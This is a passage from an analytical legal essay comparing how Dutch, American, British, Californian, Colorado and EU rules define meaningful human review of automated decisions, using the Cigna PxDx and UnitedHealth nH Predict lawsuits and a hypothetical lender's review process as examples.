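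The AP took a milder view that October, in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agreed that selection is a decision based on profiling. But it thought that a routine check or a request for more information does not normally affect people significantly enough to fall under Article 22. A public body may therefore select people by software without a special statute if it meets five conditions:

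1. It has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand.
2. It periodically checks whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. Consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can find out about the selection.

The third condition requires the official to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. In the AP's example, software picks out a tax return because first-time homeowners often make mistakes, and the official must check whether that assumption holds for this particular homeowner. The childcare benefits team would probably have failed this condition, because its members did not know which assumption to check.

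The fourth condition covers harm from the selection itself. Selection can have significant effects if the office shares the risk label with other authorities, or if being selected one year leads to selection in later years. An unannounced home visit that follows automatically from a score could also be a significant effect.

#### Çapkurt's objections

Fatma Çapkurt, who teaches administrative law at Leiden University, argues that the AP has confused good practice with the scope of Article 22. Testing for discrimination and telling people about the selection are important, but neither these steps nor the official's knowledge of the algorithm shows whether a decision was solely automated. After SCHUFA, that depends on how far the score determines what the official does.

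Her reading of the judgment is the better one, because an official may understand the model perfectly and still follow it every time, while one who knows nothing about it may judge the documents independently if the file comes without a risk label. The AP's requirement still has a practical purpose, since an official who knows that a file was labelled high-risk needs to know why in order to challenge the label. The benefits team had the worst combination, because they saw a label that could influence them but weren't given the reason for it, so they couldn't test it.

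Çapkurt also disputes that an investigation is an ordinary risk of applying for money. If the algorithm alone determines who is investigated, she thinks the choice to investigate is probably an automated decision under Article 22. When officials check every flagged application, the score fully determines who gets checked, however carefully the officials then decide about the benefit. For Article 22 to apply, the check must also affect the person significantly. A request for one missing receipt hardly does, but repeated demands for several years of paperwork, backed by the threat of a large repayment, are much more likely to.

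Her other argument relies on the European Convention on Human Rights rather than Article 22. The Convention requires a legal basis for interference with private life, and the basis must be more precise when the interference is more serious. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court considered a case in which tax inspectors had used a year of police number-plate photographs to choose drivers for manual investigation. Although people examined the selected cases, the court held that the inspectors lacked a sufficiently precise legal basis for using the photographs. Showing a breach of this kind also helps the person in practice, because Dutch courts usually exclude evidence obtained in breach of fundamental rights but do so less readily for a breach of the GDPR.

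The highest Dutch court for social security cases has accepted a general power to investigate welfare claims as a sufficient basis for risk profiling, so not every risk profile needs its own statute. The authority must still be able to explain why it checked someone.

The 2020 judgment on SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud risks, shows what a law on such systems should contain. As Çapkurt recounts, a court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation because it did not balance fraud control fairly against privacy. The legislation did not specify which objective facts could justify a report that someone posed a higher risk. It also gave no insight into the algorithm or its indicators, and people did not learn that the system had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves. An official who investigates a report cannot make up for all these gaps, especially when the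 person concerned never learns that the report exists.

#### The government's reply

The government sided with the AP. In March 2025 the state secretary for justice told parliament, in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), that the AP had not interpreted Article 22 less strictly than the EU's Court of Justice. He argued that both required human involvement that was more than a formality.

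In July, Van Marum and Struycken (2025) answered questions about Çapkurt's article in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*. They conceded that the five conditions did not fully match Article 22, but explained that the AP had written them for selection that Article 22 does not cover. They also accepted that private life needs legal protection, and pointed out that the statute that gives a public body its task can also provide the legal basis for using data.

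The ministers also agreed that without clear records it is practically impossible to establish whether a decision rested solely on profiling. Yet they refused to publish a list of all the government's profiling algorithms, because selection tools that meet the AP's conditions are not prohibited. This reasoning is circular, as Çapkurt had already objected, because no one can know whether a tool meets the conditions until someone examines how officials use it. The ministers wrote that, as far as they knew, consequences always came after meaningful human involvement.

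### More than a hundred selection tools

Five weeks later, the AP presented figures that made this hard to maintain. It had placed the tax administration under special supervision in 2024, according to a September 2025 letter from the state secretary for finance to parliament. On 8 August 2025, the AP demanded a plan for testing the administration's selection tools and gave its reasons in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025).

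The tax administration was using more than 100 such tools, mostly for private taxpayers and small businesses. The oldest dated from the mid-1990s. The administration reported that more than three-quarters of the tools had human involvement and almost 15% had none. For a few, it did not know. The AP noted that tools without human involvement may be lawful if their results have no significant effects. Even where people were involved, the administration had to find out whether their involvement was meaningful.

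Staff had based the selection criteria for 40% of the tools on general experience, which the AP does not accept as an objective justification. Fewer than 10% of the tools had criteria derived from statistical analysis. The administration had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10% and had tested very few for bias.

The AP recommended comparing the people a tool selects with a random sample, to see whether it picks out some groups too often. The sample could also show whether the tool finds more mistakes than random selection would. The officials checking the files should not know which ones the tool selected, because if they search those files harder, as the benefits team may have done, even a useless tool will appear to work.

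The AP had also slightly changed its description of a good reviewer. In 2024 it had stressed knowing exactly how the selection worked. Now, in line with guidance it had published in July, a general understanding was enough, but the reviewer also needed all the relevant data, enough time, and the ability and willingness to go against the algorithm. This is closer to Çapkurt's concern with the score's actual influence.

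The tax administration delivered its plan on 1 December 2025. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the AP called it a solid basis but warned that delays could lead to tougher enforcement. According to the annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the plan's definition of meaningful human involvement relied too much on an official's ability to judge whether the software had been right to select a case. The official must also be able to decide what happens to the taxpayer.

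The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) aims to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and to repair any defects afterwards. It also plans to assess whether risk selection needs a specific statute after all.

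## Refusals of medical cover in the United States

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Many federal and state rules reserve that judgement for a doctor or another qualified clinician, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify a profession. Unlike the people in the Medicaid eligibility cases, these patients have cover, but the insurer refuses to pay for a particular treatment.

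### How an insurer decides what is necessary

A doctor's office sends the insurer one code for the diagnosis and another for the procedure, often with clinical notes if the care is expensive. The insurer may decide before treatment (prior authorisation), while the patient is still in a nursing home, or after the bill arrives. It compares the case with a coverage policy, which lists when it considers a treatment necessary.

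Traditionally a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it. Former executives told the news organisation ProPublica that refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers found it cheaper to pay for many small tests than to question them.

Software makes it much cheaper for insurers to question claims. It can also approve claims that fit the policy, which does patients little harm. The disputes are about software that picks out claims for refusal or predicts when a patient will no longer need care.

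### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx compares the codes on a claim with a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. Cigna pays claims that match the list and sends the rest to a medical director. Former employees said that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

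Internal Cigna documents show that the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor described a faster pace of about ten seconds for 50 claims.

In one case, Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* calls this a poor example but says there is little doubt that Cigna refuses claims it should pay.

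Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review. This would save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If a traditional refusal cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing each of these claims properly would have cost more than it saved.

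Cigna rejects this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Cigna also says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal. In its formal answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine medical necessity but denied that it was an "algorithm".

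Cigna describes the doctors' work most fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. A doctor doing the review Cigna describes would probably still miss an unusual but good reason for a test if it appeared only in the patient's notes.

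#### What the judge has decided

In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the motion to dismiss the class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Judge Dale Drozd made one finding on evidence, that Cigna had not used PxDx on three of the six claimants, so those three could not pursue the claims about PxDx. He had to assume that the other claimants' allegations were true, as American judges do when ruling on a motion to dismiss.

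Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because nobody had identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. But he let three claimants pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna replied that medical directors did make those decisions. Drozd held that Cigna's reading conflicted with the plans' plain language, because a doctor who only "pushes the button" leaves the decision to the software.

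Two claimants could also rely on a California law that lets only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, refuse care as unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. Cigna argued that ERISA displaced the state law, but ERISA does not displace state laws that regulate insurance. Drozd thought the California law regulated insurance because it stopped Californians from accepting decisions by someone or something other than a clinician in return for a lower premium.

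The claimants still have to prove their account of what happened. Another claimant left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. It proposed 29 October as the deadline for the claimants to ask the judge to let them represent a wider class. The trial was set for 30 November 2027.

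### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The other major case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide federal health cover for older and some disabled people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients leaving hospital would need care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with similar past patients.

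The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care against doctors' advice. They say it stopped paying for 91-year-old Gene Lokken's rehabilitation after 19 days. They also allege that the tool has an error rate of 90%, and that managers told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of its predictions. Payerchin reports in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could cover thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

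No court has found that the tool made these decisions. Judge John Tunheim allowed only part of the case to continue on 13 February 2025 (date from Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). Federal Medicare law displaced several state-law claims because deciding them would have meant applying state standards to matters that federal rules already govern. Contract claims survived if they rested on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that describes members' plan benefits, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

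UnitedHealth said in its plan materials that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). That wording matters a great deal because a judge can compare it with what UnitedHealth did, without ruling on whether any patient needed another week of care. The Cigna claimants rely on a similar promise. An insurer could avoid this kind of claim by promising less, but it would still have to obey any law that requires a clinician.

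ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth on 9 March 2026 to hand over a wide range of documents. According to Law360, these include records on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. Such records could help the families more than the reversal rate could, because they bear directly on who was meant to decide.

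In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a "filed-rate" defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The defence generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The families had objected in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that it was more than a year late.

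### The Medicare Advantage rules

The federal rules that displaced some of the families' claims are fairly demanding. Since January 2024, a Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulation has expressly required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity based on the individual patient, considering the person's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

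Under CMS guidance of February 2024, an insurer may use a software prediction to help plan a patient's care, but may not end the care because the predicted number of days has passed. Suppose the software predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home, and her wound becomes infected on the tenth day. Somebody still has to check on day 17 whether she can walk safely, even if the software's predictions are accurate on average.

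Before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a doctor or another appropriate health professional must review the case. The reviewer needs expertise in the field of medicine relevant to the service, so a general medical licence is not always enough. The reviewer does not have to share the treating doctor's specialty.

Patients can also appeal to the insurer, and a doctor who took no part in the first decision must then reconsider any refusal based on medical necessity. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask. A nursing home patient normally gets at least two days' notice before cover ends and can make a fast appeal to an outside body.

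The rules set no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could still send a suitable specialist far too many files. But the rules do require the reviewer to consider the notes, and an inspector can check whether the reviewer opened them. If not, the review was defective, however well qualified the reviewer was.

### California's SB 1120

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has forbidden insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or a health professional competent in the clinical issues may make these decisions, and must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

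The older California law in the Cigna case already specified who had to decide. SB 1120 adds what that person must consider and regulates the software, which state officials may inspect and which may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. The act covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna does, that its system is not an algorithm. It also covers reviews after treatment. A doctor who saw only the codes and the coverage policy would struggle to meet the act's requirements.

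But SB 1120 does not protect everyone in California. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the claims, and ERISA generally stops states from applying insurance law to such plans. Medicare Advantage members have to rely on the federal rules.

### The human check in WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has mostly paid for care without requiring prior authorisation. That began to change on 1 January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Private contractors use AI to review requests for selected services. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a licensed clinician must approve any formal refusal.

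Requiring a clinician to sign off on a refusal is a weaker safeguard than SB 1120's list of what the clinician must consider. Cigna's doctors also signed their refusals. EFF, a digital rights group, points to research on how AI recommendations influence the people who review them. It has sued for records about the pilot because the public knows little about the contractors' systems.

The way CMS pays the contractors is also a concern. If a provider does not ask for authorisation, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and may earn a fee if the review ends in refusal. CMS calculates the fee from a regional price for the service and adjusts it for the contractor's quality. The adjustment may discourage bad refusals, but the contractor still has a financial reason to prefer clinicians who agree with the software.

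Appeals are also hard to obtain. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. The provider can resubmit the authorisation request with better evidence, but if it will not risk working unpaid, the patient gets neither the treatment nor an appeal.

CMS does not appear to have published figures on how often clinicians override the software or how many refusals are overturned on appeal. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* uses claims from 2019 to 2025, so it can estimate how much care the pilot might affect but not how well the reviews work. A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban the pilot, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has said that the health department should have submitted the pilot to Congress first, according to MacEachern, in *Prior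 Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*.

### What times, overrides and targets can prove

Time per case is most useful for showing that a review did not happen. One Cigna doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to documents ProPublica saw. If Dopke had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had an average of less than ten seconds for each claim. This calculation relies on the number of refusals, not on the disputed figure of 1.2 seconds. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes with a list, but not to read a patient's history. Whether the review was token therefore depends partly on what the law or the plan required the doctor to consider.

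An average can also hide differences between cases. A doctor who spends two minutes on one claim in every hundred and ignores the other 99 averages 1.2 seconds per claim. This would not help Cigna much, because 99 patients would have had no review at all. A long average doesn't prove that the reviews were good either, since a file can stay open while the doctor does something else. Van Terheyden's appeal presumably took far longer than 1.2 seconds to review, but the doctor still decided it wrongly.

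The alleged 90% error rate in the UnitedHealth case is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and it would not be known whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct. Reversal rates on appeal are therefore poor evidence of the overall error rate, as they are for social media platforms.

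The rate at which the first reviewer overrides the software is more useful, because it covers every case the software proposed to refuse. Even a rate of zero is ambiguous, but an auditor could test what it means by slipping in some files where the refusal is clearly wrong.

The insurance broker NFP mentions a Senate committee report that found AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals of care after a hospital stay. This surge is weaker evidence, because some of the refusals may have been correct and it does not show how carefully anybody reviewed them.

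Staff targets can be more informative than review times or override rates because they show whether a reviewer was free to disagree. If nH Predict estimates 20 days, a margin of 1% is about five hours. A case manager held to that margin for every patient has almost no power to override the estimate, even if the job description grants it. If the target applies to the average, the manager can give one patient an extra week only by ending other patients' care early. The families still have to prove that the target existed and that it influenced the clinicians who signed the refusals. If they do, UnitedHealth could struggle to show that the reviewer was free to change the result, even if it produced a long and careful review of each file. The Amsterdam court saw the same weakness in review that was merely symbolic.

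## How recent laws and regulators define meaningful involvement

The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely on promises that a clinician would decide, so judges have to work out what those promises required. Newer laws and guidance are meant to define in advance what a reviewer must know and be able to do. Their requirements overlap a lot, but a reviewer who meets one standard can fail another, and the consequences of failing differ even more.

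Suppose a lender has an employee review the refusals its software recommends. For one applicant, the screen shows a score of 580 and a recommendation to refuse. The employee has two minutes for each file, or 240 files in an eight-hour day. Confirming a refusal takes one click, but an override needs a manager's approval. The employee has overridden three of the last thousand recommended refusals.

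A rate of three in a thousand proves little, since the software may be very good. The approval rule is more worrying because it makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing, as the consultants' plan for Michigan's fraud examiners would have done.

### Britain's move from prohibition to permission

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new articles generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

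Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions on solely automated decisions. An organisation may base one on sensitive data, such as health records, only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An organisation also cannot make a solely automated decision if its legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved public purposes for which it does not have to weigh its interests against the person's.

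Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

An ordinary loan application rarely involves health data, so a British lender can now use software alone to refuse it without needing an exception. Whether the employee's two-minute review counts as meaningful now determines whether the applicant gets the four safeguards, not whether the lender may automate the decision.

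Reviewing refusals only when applicants ask could be better than token review of every refusal. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month and staff spend two minutes confirming each refusal, which takes about 333 hours. If the lender stops doing this and 2% of those applicants ask for a human, it can spend 40 minutes on each of the 200 cases and still save 200 hours. The other 9,800 applicants lose a review that was worth very little. They lose much more if the lender had been reviewing files properly and stops because the law no longer gives it a reason to continue.

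Because disability claims involve health data, a benefits office that decides them by software has to satisfy Article 22B as well as provide the safeguards.

The act also uses a much weaker definition for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The lender's employee plainly has that opportunity, so the refusals would not be entirely automated under this test, even if the employee read very few files. Article 22A, however, requires the involvement itself to be meaningful.

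Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which Parliament must approve, specifying whether a described type of case has meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to rule out reviewers who need permission to disagree, or to declare a two-minute review sufficient.

British courts may also treat credit scores differently from the EU. The SCHUFA ruling came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it.

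### The British regulator's draft criteria

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
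- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The employee meets the first criterion because the refusal has not gone out yet, but has no authority to grant the loan. The manager can grant it but sees only the files that the employee wants to approve, so nobody with that authority looked at the applications behind the 997 confirmed refusals. The employee also sees no data beyond the score. The refusals are therefore probably solely automated under the draft, and a longer review wouldn't change that.

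The lender could fix both problems by showing the employee the whole file and dropping the approval rule. Two minutes might then be enough for an application with one obvious obstacle, such as a recent bankruptcy, but hardly enough to compare six months of bank statements with the applicant's stated income. The draft sets no minimum review time.

It is stricter about coverage. Reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, not just in occasional spot checks. If the lender carefully examines one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. The people who designed the system don't count as reviewers, nor does anyone who only enters the data. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part in each decision.

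The ICO's draft guidance could leave some benefits claimants without the safeguards. It does not regard software as making its own decision when the software just applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A lender could not rely on this exception, because a credit score evaluates the applicant. But many benefits systems only apply if–then rules, and Robodebt's averaging was also a rule that people had set. Although the ICO counts the refusal of a benefit as a decision with legal effect, its example of an automated benefits decision involves profiling. An agency that profiles nobody might argue that its software makes no decisions, and the final guidance should rule out that argument.

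#### Review after the decision

If the refusals are solely automated, the applicant can ask for a human to review them afterwards. The draft calls this "human intervention", to distinguish it from the "human involvement" that exempts a decision from the rules. The reviewer needs much the same training and authority in both cases. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the later reviewer should also consider any new evidence the applicant supplies. The lender must act on the request within a month, or up to two months more if the request is complex.

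Before that, the lender must explain the particular decision, and repeating its privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should include the factors that contributed to the decision and whether data from another company influenced it. For example, an applicant whose credit file wrongly includes someone else's arrears should learn that arrears affected the decision and that a credit bureau supplied the data.

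The ICO wants organisations to monitor these reviews too, because a system may be performing badly if reviewers often change its decisions. As with appeals against platforms, a low rate of changes would not prove that the system is performing well.

#### The status of the draft

The ICO does not seem to have finished this guidance. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version will remain available until the update is final, and the update will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its "forthcoming" guidance in this area as a next step. Lenders already have to obey Articles 22A to 22D, but the five criteria could still change.

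### When a British official signs

Once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the safeguards of Article 22C no longer apply, but if that person works for a public authority, the general law on official decisions still applies. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this law requires officials to find out whether they should trust the software.

The argument starts with a school dispute from the 1970s, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but it had little time to select pupils for them and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to return to the previous one, but he had not established whether the council could select pupils adequately without the teachers. Lord Diplock concluded that the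 minister hadn't taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed.

When a benefits official rejects a claim because software rated it as high-risk, reasonable inquiry, in Huq's view, covers both the claimant's circumstances and the software's suitability and reliability. How much the benefits authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the software's output.

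No court is known to have extended *Tameside* this far, and the existing standard is lenient. As Huq explains, authorities mostly choose what to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The fact that another inquiry would have been sensible is not enough.

The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the standard is adequate because the more the authority relies on the software, the more important information about the software becomes to a rational decision.

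The two approaches could produce different results when an agency's failings are real but not extreme. For example, an agency might have tested its tool on 5,000 past claims and found it accurate overall, but never checked how well it works for people with irregular earnings. A judge applying the lenient standard might say that another test would have been desirable but that the agency had enough evidence. The claimant would have a better chance under Craig's approach. Huq's argument would be most useful against an agency that had tested nothing, or one that didn't tell its officials why the software had selected a file, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits office.

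A private lender has no such duty, so the refused borrower in the example gains nothing from this.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, published its guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. It covers involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises its four parts:

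1. **People.** Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including ones the software did not use, and know enough about AI.
2. **Technology and design.** The interface must be clear, present data in context and help prevent automation bias.
3. **Process.** Reviewers need suitable timing, a manageable workload and genuine authority to override.
4. **Governance.** The organisation must have written policies, train its reviewers and monitor their work, including how often they override the software.

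This is guidance, so a court could take a different view. But it covers the working conditions that make review fail, which Article 22 does not mention. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the guidance, notes that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

The lender's employee does badly on at least three of the four parts. The screen leaves out most of the relevant factors, 240 files a day is a heavy load, and someone else has the authority to override. Monitoring would reveal the 0.3% override rate, which should prompt the lender to review a sample of refusals.

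In its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which data are relevant. Software might treat an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected for their safety. A reviewer can recognise both mistakes, but may have to contact the person first about the missing address.

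The AP wanted limits on what information reviewers could collect. Data protection law limits the use of unnecessary or sensitive information, and a request for more documents can itself be a burden, as the parents in the childcare benefits scandal found. The AP also acknowledged in the draft that people have biases, and that software is better suited to assessing some factors, such as a minimum number of years of work experience.

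Precise numbers can also make reviewers doubt their own judgement. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm gives a job applicant 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer thinks the applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt that judgement, because an impression is harder to justify than a score. The lender's approval rule would make this worse, because an employee with a vague but sound suspicion that 580 is too low would have to defend it to a manager, but could accept the score without defending it.

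The draft's chapter on technology covers how much data the screen shows and in what order. The lender could show the applicant's income and existing debts first, ask the employee for a provisional view and only then reveal the score, so that the employee at least has an opinion to compare it with.

The AP was more optimistic about systems that follow fixed rules, for which it thought organisations could generally arrange meaningful intervention well. Reviewers can understand such systems, since anybody can read a decision tree, but that doesn't help if they have to obey the rules, as Michigan's staff did. In its draft, the AP recognised a related danger, that attention to the reviewer could hide that the decision itself was unethical.

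The guidance does not settle when an output counts as a "decision" or when it significantly affects someone, so following all four parts would not protect a Dutch lender's credit bureau from the SCHUFA ruling.

### California and Colorado

California adopted its final privacy regulations on automated decisions in the same month as the Dutch guidance appeared, July 2025, and Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance* discusses the two together. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. Involvement has three elements. The person must:

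- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

All three elements are required, so the lender's employee would fail the test even with perfect training, because the employee lacks authority. The employee also fails the second element because the screen shows only the score and recommendation. The regulations don't specify how long the analysis should take or require a record of it, so a business with a bad process could claim to meet the second element, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

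A business that fails the test must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. Instead of an opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a person who understands the output and has the power to overturn the decision.

The test has a limited effect on lenders. The regulations count decisions about financial and lending services as significant, but California's privacy act exempts personal data already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what a bank collects on a loan application. A landlord who screens tenants with software is much more likely to need a reviewer who meets the three elements.

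California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, requires a manager to support any AI-driven dismissal or discipline with other evidence, such as performance reviews, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). An investigator can check whether that evidence exists without guessing what the manager was thinking. Michigan's 2016 law on fraud findings similarly requires an employee to examine evidence of intent.

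The other evidence may not be independent of the automated recommendation. If the same software tracks a warehouse worker's speed, writes the performance review and recommends dismissal, the review and the recommendation share a single source. Evidence the manager gathers after deciding is not much better. A similar rule for the lender would require the employee to find a reason besides the score to justify the refusal, such as high existing debt. This would be better than just clicking "confirm", though some correct refusals might take longer.

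Colorado's 2023 privacy rules are unusual because they recognise a category between automated and human decisions. They treat processing as "human involved" if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the result. If a person reviews the output but does less than this, the processing is only "human reviewed", and the company must respect a request to opt out just as if no one had reviewed it. The lender's employee closely fits the "human reviewed" category, but the applicant cannot rely on these rules because Colorado's privacy act exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

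Colorado's AI legislation does cover lenders. The AI Act it passed in 2024 included a right for consumers to appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and appears to have replaced it with a narrower law in 2026, before it took effect. The new law would start in January 2027 and require human review only to the extent commercially reasonable.

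*Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, early December 2026) reported that the state's Department of Law had adopted rules covering loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending. The rules may therefore protect a borrower whose lender automatically refuses to postpone a payment, as well as an applicant who was denied a loan. They also specify when a company may decline a request for human review. An exception based on cost would be hardest on people with small loans. A $25 review would be a trivial expense on a mortgage but could exceed the lender's profit on a $300 loan, even though the person borrowing $300 may need the money more urgently.

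### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits.

Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build the systems and requires them to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

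Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to organisations, such as banks and benefits offices, that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

These duties do not require a person to examine every refusal. A manager who monitors the scoring system and can stop it might provide the oversight that Article 26 requires, even if the software refuses thousands of applicants without anyone reviewing their applications. The lender could therefore comply with these duties and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

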